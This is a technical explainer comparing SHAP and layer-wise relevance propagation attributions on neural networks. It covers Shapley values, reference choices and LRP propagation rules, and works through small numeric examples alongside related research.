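# Comparing SHAP and LRP Feature Attributions on the Same Neural Network

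## How SHAP and LRP assign credit to input features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. Each gives every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's blood pressure, a number called an attribution for its part in the prediction. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to find out which pixels count for or against an image classifier's decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a game-theory formula for sharing out a joint payoff to the inputs of a model. It also placed LRP in the same mathematical family as SHAP. Although the methods are related, they start from different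 totals and divide them differently, so an attribution of 2 from SHAP need not mean the same as a 2 from LRP.

### The network and its outputs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Neuron $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function $g$:

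$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = g(z_k)$$

A common choice for $g$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed, and the network is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into an output.

In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function, or the sigmoid when there are two classes, then converts logits into probabilities. An explanation can start from either, and the choice changes the attributions because the conversion compresses large scores. Raising a logit from 0 to 1 moves the sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 barely moves it. LRP normally starts from the logit. Bach and colleagues did so for handwritten digits,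 and Samek, Arras and colleagues give the same instruction in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. SHAP works on either output. Lundberg and Lee's digit experiment mixed the two: SHAP explained the network's final output, while DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, explained a normalized version of the last linear layer. Anyone comparing SHAP with LRP should first make sure both explain the same output.

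SHAP and LRP both produce local explanations, which are sets of attributions for a single input. The analyst can then add a global ranking, which orders the features over a whole dataset, usually by the average size of their local attributions. A feature can be decisive for one input and irrelevant to the next, which is why Samek and colleagues distinguish explanation from feature selection, which either keeps or drops a feature for all inputs.

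### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game. The game has a set $N$ of $d$ players and a value function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(S)$ that any subset $S$ of the players could earn on its own. Player $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

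The difference in the large brackets is what player $i$ adds to the payoff by joining $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when player $i$ arrives.

Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions (taking the payoff of the empty set as zero). The shares add up to $v(N)$. Two players who add the same amount to every subset get equal shares. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026) retell the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. It starts with games that pay 1 when every member of a team $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team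 add nothing, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so the condition on sums then determines the shares in any game.

The proof takes the value function as given. SHAP becomes a method for explaining networks only through the choice of that function, and most disputes about SHAP concern this choice.

### What the model outputs when features are absent

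SHAP treats the features as players in a game and the network's output as the payoff. A network with $d$ inputs cannot run on fewer than $d$ numbers, so SHAP needs a value function that defines the output when only the features in a subset $S$ are present.

The marginal value function fills the gaps from background data, a sample of other inputs that serves as the reference:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

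Here $x_S$ holds the actual values of the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds values for the other features from a background input $x'$. In practice, the analyst keeps the features in $S$, copies the rest from each background row, runs the network on each resulting input and averages the outputs. With no features present, every value comes from the background, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the network's average output over the background data, called the base value. With all features present, $v(N)$ is the network's output $f(x)$.

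The conditional value function takes the average output among inputs that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr)$$

The conditional version preserves the relations between features. If a patient's height is known, it fills in weights typical of that height, while the marginal version may pair a height of two metres with the weight of a child. However, the conditional version requires estimating conditional averages from data, which is hard with many features.

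Marginal and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent and generally differ otherwise. Suppose a network uses height but doesn't use weight. Marginal SHAP gives weight an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP usually gives it a nonzero attribution, because knowing the weight changes the best guess about height and therefore the expected output. Sarpong and Commey describe a standing dispute over the two versions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they recommend the marginal one for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal SHAP tests the model on inputs that never occur. Both complaints seem right, but they concern different questions. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for studying what a network does with its inputs. It is also the fairer comparison for LRP, which gives no relevance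 to an input whose connection weights are all zero.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function but assumed independent features to calculate them, which replaces the conditional function with the marginal one. As a result, the values most software returns can differ from the paper's definition when features are correlated. SHAP values also depend on the background sample, so two different attributions for the same input can both be correct. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) as an example. The two features split the credit equally against a reference of (0, 0), but $x_2$ gets all of it against (1, 0) because $x_1$ already has its final value.

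### Exact SHAP, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP

Exact SHAP evaluates $v$ on all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, gets around this with a regression. It draws a sample of subsets and finds $v(S)$ for each by running the network on hybrids with the background data. It then fits a linear model whose inputs are zeros and ones marking which features were present. Each subset of size $s$ carries the weight

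$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

which is largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For the empty and the full subset the weight is infinite, so the software treats those two as constraints that the fit must meet exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all subsets included, the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. With a sample they are estimates, and the sample may need to be large. The digit experiment used 50,000 draws.

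Exact SHAP and KernelSHAP are model-agnostic, meaning that they only submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. They would work equally well on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a program behind a web interface. Two networks that compute the same function also have identical exact SHAP values, even if their internal structure differs.

Lundberg and Lee list DeepSHAP under model-specific methods. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference in output back through the layers. DeepSHAP computes SHAP values for small parts of the network, such as one activation function or one pooling unit, where a direct formula exists. It divides each value by the part's change in input to get a multiplier, $\phi_i/(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, and chains the multipliers backwards from output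 to input. This is fast but approximate, because chaining the SHAP values of the parts does not generally give the SHAP values of the whole network. DeepSHAP works more like LRP than like KernelSHAP. Agreement between DeepSHAP and LRP is therefore weaker corroboration than agreement between LRP and a method that does not read the weights, since DeepSHAP and LRP both make a backward pass through the same weights.

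### How LRP passes relevance from output to input

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass on the input being explained and stores every neuron's activation. It does not average over other inputs. It then sets the relevance of the output neuron for the class of interest to that neuron's logit, and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.

Next comes the backward pass. Neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$ and hands it down to the neurons that feed it. The simplest propagation rule divides it in proportion to what each of them contributed in the forward pass, $a_j w_{jk}$. A neuron in the lower layer usually feeds several neurons above, so it adds up the portions it receives:

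$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

LRP repeats this step layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input features. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged.

If the portions that leave each neuron add up to what it held, the total is the same in every layer. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, prove it in one line. Writing $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the portion that goes from $k$ to $j$,

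$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k$$

This is the conservation property, and it carries the logit intact from the top of the network to the inputs.

Conservation is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced LRP. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different calculations can satisfy. One of their examples divides a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The relevances sum to the output, but every feature gets the same sign as the prediction, including features that pushed the output the other way. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual relevances are sensible, which depends on the propagation rule.

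### The propagation rules

The proportional rule above is LRP-0. It treats positive and negative contributions alike and stays close to the function the network computes. But when the two nearly cancel, the denominator $z_k$ is close to zero and the portions become very large, with opposite signs. Explanations become noisy in deep networks, so Samek and colleagues would keep LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers.

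LRP-epsilon adds a small constant with the same sign as $z_k$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The constant keeps the portions bounded and absorbs some relevance, mostly at neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory. A larger constant absorbs more relevance. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for fully connected layers, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

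LRP-gamma, a later addition from 2019, gives extra weight to positive connections. With $w^{+}$ for the positive part of a weight,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^{+})}\, R_k$$

where the sum over $l$ includes the bias, as if it were a neuron with activation 1. The purpose is stability in the lower layers of image networks, where the separate positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to disentangle.

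LRP-alpha-beta handles positive and negative contributions in separate sums:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{+}}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^{+}} - \beta\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{-}}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^{-}} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

By choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the analyst decides how much negative relevance may appear. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ there is none (for a positive logit), and LRP-gamma approaches this same rule as $\gamma$ grows. Using the same digit classifier and the same digits each time, Montavon and colleagues found that negative relevance made up 5% of the total at $\alpha = 2$ and 30% at $\alpha = 3$, where it began to look random. The 2015 paper writes the rule with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so mixing sources can cause errors. For example, putting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ into that version would triple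 the relevance at every layer.

Many applications combine LRP rules. A 2020 study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the epsilon rule for the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it. It also rescaled the heatmaps to lie between −1 and 1, so the relevances no longer add up to the logit. The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that a layer's inputs are positive, so a first layer that receives negative values, which are common in standardized measurements, needs a different rule. "LRP" in a paper's methods section can therefore refer to quite different calculations, as can "SHAP".

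### Two different totals

With the marginal or the conditional value function, SHAP values add up to the output minus the base value. Relevances add up to the output itself, provided that conservation holds:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing), \qquad\qquad \sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

If the network's average logit is well above zero and an input produces exactly that average, its SHAP values sum to zero, while its LRP relevances sum to the full logit. If an input's logit is positive but below average, the two totals have opposite signs.

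The second equation usually holds only approximately. Biases absorb part of the relevance, so under LRP-0 the portions leaving neuron $k$ add up to $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$. The epsilon rule loses some more by design. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the relevances add up to exactly the logit only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a handy way to test an LRP program.

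A linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ shows how SHAP and LRP differ in their reference. The marginal SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, with the average taken over the background data, and its LRP-0 relevance is $w_i x_i$. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets no relevance, but it gets a nonzero SHAP value if neither its weight nor its mean is zero. The SHAP base value is $b + \sum_i w_i \mathbb{E}[x_i]$. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$ alone, which is right for features with a mean of zero. If the SHAP reference is a single input of all zeros, the two methods give identical attributions for a linear model.

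That special case lies behind the claim that SHAP and LRP belong together. Lundberg and Lee defined an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They put LRP in this class on the strength of an earlier observation by Shrikumar and colleagues that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. They then proved that, once the meaning of "absent" is settled, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties together. Local accuracy requires the attributions plus $\phi_0$ to add up to the output, and missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. The third property, consistency, concerns a change to the model: if a feature's contribution to every subset stays the same or rises, its attribution must not fall.

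The theorem does not show that LRP approximates SHAP. The additive form is a weak constraint, because any list of numbers with the right total satisfies it. The theorem also assumes a single definition of an absent feature, whereas SHAP uses a background sample and LRP uses zero. In a network with biases, some neurons are active even when the input is all zeros, so generally no input could set every activation to zero. Bach and colleagues stressed that LRP needs no second input for comparison. Even with the same reference, the two methods would divide credit differently, because the Shapley formula averages over subsets of features and LRP splits relevance by local proportions inside the network. LRP's propagation rules also do not guarantee consistency.

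### Where the methods are in use in 2026

The choice of SHAP version depends mostly on the type of model. Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP for collections of decision trees, where it calculates exact values quickly, and KernelSHAP as the default for models that can only be queried. For neural networks and other differentiable models, they list GradientSHAP, an approximation that takes little compute and averages gradients between the input and background examples.

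Much recent work on LRP concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The rules above do not cover them, because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights (the output of a softmax) and the value vectors. One extension, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. Another, AttnLRP, assigns half to each factor and then needs a further rule for the softmax. Arras and colleagues note that this softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Its formula multiplies by the scores entering the softmax, so it returns no relevance when those scores are zero, however much arrives.

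When a network multiplies features together, the relevance LRP assigns to each can also depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. Equal splitting gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. The output is 24 in both cases, and exact SHAP with a zero reference gives each feature 8. The paper also reports that, in the language model BERT, CP-LRP tracked the effect of deleting single words better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete many words in order of relevance. Deleting one feature from an otherwise complete input is one of the comparisons in the Shapley average, so this is partly a test of closeness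 to SHAP, and it does not settle which variant describes the network better.

Researchers still use LRP despite these open questions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs on the graph of operations that deep-learning software records during the forward pass. The term "model-agnostic" in the paper's title means that the method is not tied to one architecture, but unlike KernelSHAP, it still needs access to the network's internals. *CRANE* (2026) applies LRP to multilingual language models and uses the relevance of hidden neurons to find those that serve a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores during text generation to reduce false statements in models that handle both images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) works with forecasting networks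 and averages each input's absolute relevance over many predictions to get a single score for that input.

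## One small network explained both ways

SHAP and LRP can disagree about which input matters more even in a classifier with two inputs and no hidden layer. Take the logit

$$f(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 2\,x_2 - 5$$

and suppose that in the background data $x_1$ averages 10 and $x_2$ averages 0. At the input (11, 1) the logit is 5.5 + 2 − 5 = 2.5.

### The reference in a linear model

When $x_1$ joins a subset of known features, its actual value of 11 replaces background values that average 10. Nothing else in the formula changes, so the average output rises by 0.5 × (11 − 10) = 0.5, whether or not $x_2$ is already known. The same argument works for any linear model. For every subset $S$ without feature $i$,

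$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i x_i - w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i] = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

Adding a feature changes the output by the same amount for every subset, so that amount is the feature's SHAP value, which is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The base value is 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 0 − 5 = 0, so the two SHAP values add up to the network's output of 2.5.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 2.5 at the output and divides it in proportion to the contributions, 5.5 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$. The result depends on whether the denominator includes the bias of −5. If it does, the denominator is 2.5, and $x_1$ gets 5.5 and $x_2$ gets 2. These add up to 7.5 instead of 2.5 because the remaining −5 is assigned to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is 7.5, and the features get about 1.83 and 0.67, which add up to 2.5.

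SHAP gives $x_2$ four times as much credit as $x_1$, and LRP gives $x_1$ almost three times as much as $x_2$. Neither result contains an error. With the bias in the denominator, the LRP relevance is $w_i x_i$, which exceeds the SHAP value by $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$. This difference is 5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, for every input. LRP credits $x_1$ with everything it adds to the logit, while SHAP credits it only with what it adds beyond the 5 it adds for an average input. Koenen and Wright (2024) draw the same contrast in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They argue that attribution methods disagree more because they measure effects differently than because they differ in quality.

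Zero is sometimes the natural reference. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If the person puts \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the contributions relative to zero are \$105,000 and \$10,000. This is a sensible account of where the money came from, since zero means no investment. But if the average customer also puts \$100,000 into the first investment, SHAP with those customers as background data assigns it a contribution of zero. That is the right answer for someone who wants to know why this person will end up richer or poorer than others.

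An example from climate science shows how much the choice of reference can matter. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that predicts global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a reference of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they fell broadly across the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850–1880 as the reference, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans. Both maps are defensible. SHAP requires the user to choose a reference, whereas LRP has a built-in one that is easy to overlook.

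### Moving the zero point

The zero point that LRP measures from depends on how the data are coded. Replacing $x_1$ with $u = x_1 - 10$ and adjusting the bias to match rewrites the logit as $0.5u + 2x_2$ without changing the weights or any output. The input (11, 1) becomes (1, 1), and LRP-0 now gives 0.5 and 2, the same as the SHAP values. The SHAP values do not change, because the background data shift with the input.

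In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested attribution methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained it on pixels coded from 0 to 1, then built a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. The two networks made identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, but LRP produced different heatmaps for them. In another experiment, they calculated a shift that would make the gradient multiplied by the input show a hand-drawn cat for a chosen digit. Methods with an explicit reference reliably give both networks the same heatmap only if the reference shifts with the input. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a reference to the input, passed the first test with a black image as its reference but failed it with a vector of zeros, which stays fixed.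 SHAP with a fixed reference of zeros would fail for the same reason.

Standardizing the inputs to a mean of zero is therefore a simple way to bring LRP's reference closer to SHAP's. Higgs and colleagues note that the implicit reference then becomes the average state, although that state may never occur. Standardizing also produces negative inputs, which cause a problem for LRP-gamma. When an input is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, so the rule strengthens negative contributions instead of positive ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents a generalized gamma rule that handles both positive and negative inputs.

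### Explaining the probability

Someone who wants to know why the classifier is 92% confident might explain the probability instead of the logit. For SHAP this takes more than the feature means, because the average of the sigmoid over the background data is not the sigmoid of the average logit. The single reference (10, 0) keeps the arithmetic short, and on the logit it gives the same SHAP values as before, 0.5 and 2. The four combinations of actual and reference values are:

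| Features with their actual value | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 2.5 | 0.924 |

There are two possible orders of arrival, so each SHAP value is the average of two differences:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.622 - 0.500) + (0.924 - 0.881)\bigr] \approx 0.083$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.881 - 0.500) + (0.924 - 0.622)\bigr] \approx 0.341$$

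The attributions add up to 0.424, the rise in probability from the reference. The order in which features are added now matters, although it didn't for the logit. Adding $x_1$ first raises the probability by 0.122, but adding it after $x_2$ raises it by only 0.043, because the probability is already close to 1.

Here the ratio between the two features barely changes, from 4 to about 4.1. With larger logits the effect is severe. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, consider the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ with a reference of zero. If $x_1$ is 100 and $x_2$ is 0, then $x_1$ gets 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, so the credit for $x_1$ halves because a second feature pointed the same way. On the logit, $x_1$ gets 100 in both cases. (Their numbers come from DeepLIFT, but exact SHAP gives the same ones.)

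When there are several classes, a feature that raises every class's logit by the same amount has no effect on the softmax probabilities, but an explanation of any single logit still gives it credit. Shrikumar and colleagues solve this by averaging each unit's last-layer weights over the classes and subtracting that average from each of those weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the feature no longer gets credit.

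Switching to the probability affects LRP quite differently. Its relevances are proportional to the starting value, so starting from the probability of 0.924 instead of the logit of 2.5 multiplies every relevance by 0.37. With the bias in the denominator, $x_1$ gets 2.03 and $x_2$ gets 0.74. Their ratio stays the same, and the relevances don't reflect the flattening of the sigmoid. At (10, 0) the calculation fails because the probability is 0.5 but LRP-0 divides by the logit, which is zero.

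### A neuron that can switch off

In the linear example, SHAP with a reference of (0, 0) would give 5.5 and 2, the same as LRP-0. Once the network has a ReLU, the two methods can differ even when they share a reference. An example is a single neuron without a bias, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which outputs 1 at the input (3, 2).

SHAP with a zero reference again averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and $x_2$ then lowers it to 1. If $x_2$ is added first, the neuron stays at zero, and $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The average contribution is 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

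LRP-0 splits the output in proportion to the contributions, 3 and −2, which add up to 1, so $x_1$ gets 3 and $x_2$ gets −2. LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive weight, which changes the contributions to 6 and −2. These add up to 4, so the features get 1.5 and −0.5. LRP-$\alpha\beta$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ counts only positive contributions, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The table adds two more inputs and a fourth LRP rule.

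| Method | (3, 2), output 1 | (4, 1), output 3 | (2, 3), output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, zero reference | 2, −1 | 3.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| LRP-0 | 3, −2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 3.43, −0.43 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2, −1 | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

Every pair of attributions adds up to the output, but the attribution for $x_2$ at (3, 2) ranges from 0 to −2 across the methods, so an equal total does not make the individual attributions comparable. The network has no bias terms and all the methods explain the same output, so the differences come from how each method divides that output between the inputs.

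The last row shows that agreement at one input can be misleading. The rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ matches SHAP exactly at (3, 2), but at (4, 1) its value for $x_2$ is six times SHAP's. For this neuron, the two methods agree only when $x_1 = 1.5x_2$.

The other LRP rows are more closely related to SHAP. When $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and both are positive, LRP-0 gives the attributions obtained by adding $x_1$ first, and the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives those obtained by adding $x_2$ first. SHAP lies halfway between them. This relation is specific to a neuron with two opposed inputs and does not carry over to whole networks, but it shows what each rule leaves out. LRP-0 does not reflect that $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1$ is absent, and the other rule does not reflect that $x_2$ lowers the output by 2 when $x_1$ is present.

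Higgs and colleagues describe choosing an LRP rule as implicitly choosing a reference. Each rule moves a neuron's inputs in a particular direction until its output reaches zero, and it attributes the output to the changes in those inputs. For this neuron at (3, 2), LRP-0 shrinks both inputs proportionally and ends at (0, 0). The rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ shrinks only $x_1$ and ends at (2, 2). It leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so $x_2$ receives zero attribution. LRP-gamma shrinks $x_1$ by half and $x_2$ by a quarter, ending at (1.5, 1.5). In a deep network, every neuron has its own reference point, so usually no single input can serve as the matching reference for SHAP.

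The choice of rule also matters in a trained network. Higgs and colleagues built a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation model of chaos. They correlated the attributions from different methods over 500 inputs. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma each had a correlation of 0.95 with the gradient multiplied by the input. The correlation for the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was 0.68, or 0.50 when they ignored the signs, even though they used this rule in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the rest.

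At (2, 3) the neuron is off, so there is no relevance to pass down and all the LRP rules give zero to both features. SHAP gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ would have produced an output if $x_2$ had not suppressed it. Whether that counts as a contribution depends on the definition, but a doctor whose patient has one strong warning sign and one strong reassuring sign would probably want to see both.

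DeepSHAP is not always exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference, although Sarpong and Commey write that it is. For the same neuron at (3, 2) with a zero reference, the ReLU's input and output both change by 1, so its multiplier is 1 and DeepSHAP gives 3 and −2. These are the LRP-0 values, whereas exact SHAP gives 2 and −1. A program that reports "SHAP values" for a neural network may therefore return the same numbers as LRP.

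No method that assigns one number per feature can reproduce the effect of every removal in this network. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 2, and setting both to zero lowers it by 1. Attributions of 1 and −2 match the first two changes, but they do not add up to 1, so they miss the third. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for a group of methods that includes LRP-epsilon and integrated gradients, attributions match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. The example shows that this limit also applies to SHAP.

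### LRP-0 as gradient times input

In both examples, LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives each feature its value times the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that feature. For the logit, multiplying the gradient (0.5, 2) by the input (11, 1) gives 5.5 and 2. For the active ReLU neuron, multiplying the gradient (1, −1) by the input (3, 2) gives 3 and −2.

This holds for ReLU networks of any depth. At the output, the relevance is the logit itself, which is the output's value times a gradient of 1. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. A neuron that is off has an activation of zero and so no relevance. A neuron that is on has $a_k = z_k$, which cancels the denominator of LRP-0:

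$$R_j = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\; z_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{on}} w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The last step uses the chain rule, so the layer below has the same property, as does every layer down to the inputs, where $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

The proof requires LRP-0 in every layer, with the biases included in the denominators, though the biases need not be zero. The explanation must start from the logit, and the network must not multiply computed quantities together, which a transformer's attention mechanism does. The activation function must also satisfy $g(z)/z = g'(z)$. Shrikumar and colleagues, who gave an early version of the proof, require only a piecewise linear function, but that condition is not sufficient. A function that rises to 1 and then stays flat is piecewise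 linear, but in the flat part its gradient is zero while $g(z)/z$ isn't.

LRP-0 can be unstable with other activation functions. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so $g(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. On networks trained to recognize digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon gave no meaningful attributions with sigmoid or softplus activations, because the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels.

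The epsilon rule breaks the equality slightly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ReLU neuron's attributions at (3, 2) are 2.73 and −1.82 instead of 3 and −2. Arras and colleagues point out that multiplying the gradient by the input avoids the division, so it needs no stabilizing constant, whose size is somewhat arbitrary.

Like exact SHAP, LRP-0 depends only on the function that a ReLU network computes. Other LRP rules also depend on how the network computes it. For positive inputs, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ outputs $x_1$. At (3, 2), its hidden neurons output 5 and 2, and the network outputs 3. SHAP with a zero reference and LRP-0 both give 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ sends all the relevance to the first hidden neuron, which divides it into 1.8 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for $x_2$. So $x_2$ gets two fifths of the credit for an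 output that it cannot change. This division is in a sense a correct record of what passed through the first neuron, but it is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

The other consequence is that LRP-0 shares a weakness of gradients, which describe the network's behavior only near the input. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plotted, the gradient times the input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. They attribute such failures to zero gradients, like that of the ReLU neuron at (2, 3). Although this evidence is a single plotted sequence from the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, the mechanism it illustrates is real.

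### Where the bias goes

Sources differ on whether LRP's denominator includes the bias. Ancona and colleagues include it, as does the TU Berlin LRP tutorial in its general formula for LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma. Kindermans and colleagues omit it. Montavon and colleagues' sample code for the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ sets the bias to zero before dividing the relevance.

In the linear example, the choice multiplies both relevances by the same factor, since 1.83 and 0.67 are each a third of 5.5 and 2. This might suggest that the bias affects only the scale. With a hidden layer that is no longer true, because each neuron has its own bias and so its own factor. Take

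$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

at (2, 2), where the hidden neurons are 1 and 2 and the output is 3. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 gives 2 to each feature, and the bias keeps −1. Without it, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 2. The features are equal under one convention, and $x_2$ is twice as important under the other.

SHAP with a zero reference also gives 1 and 2, but this does not show that leaving out the bias is generally better. In the linear example, LRP-0 agreed with SHAP under a zero reference because it included the bias. SHAP gives the bias no separate share. A constant in the logit goes into the base value, while a bias inside a ReLU affects the attributions by shifting the point at which the neuron switches on.

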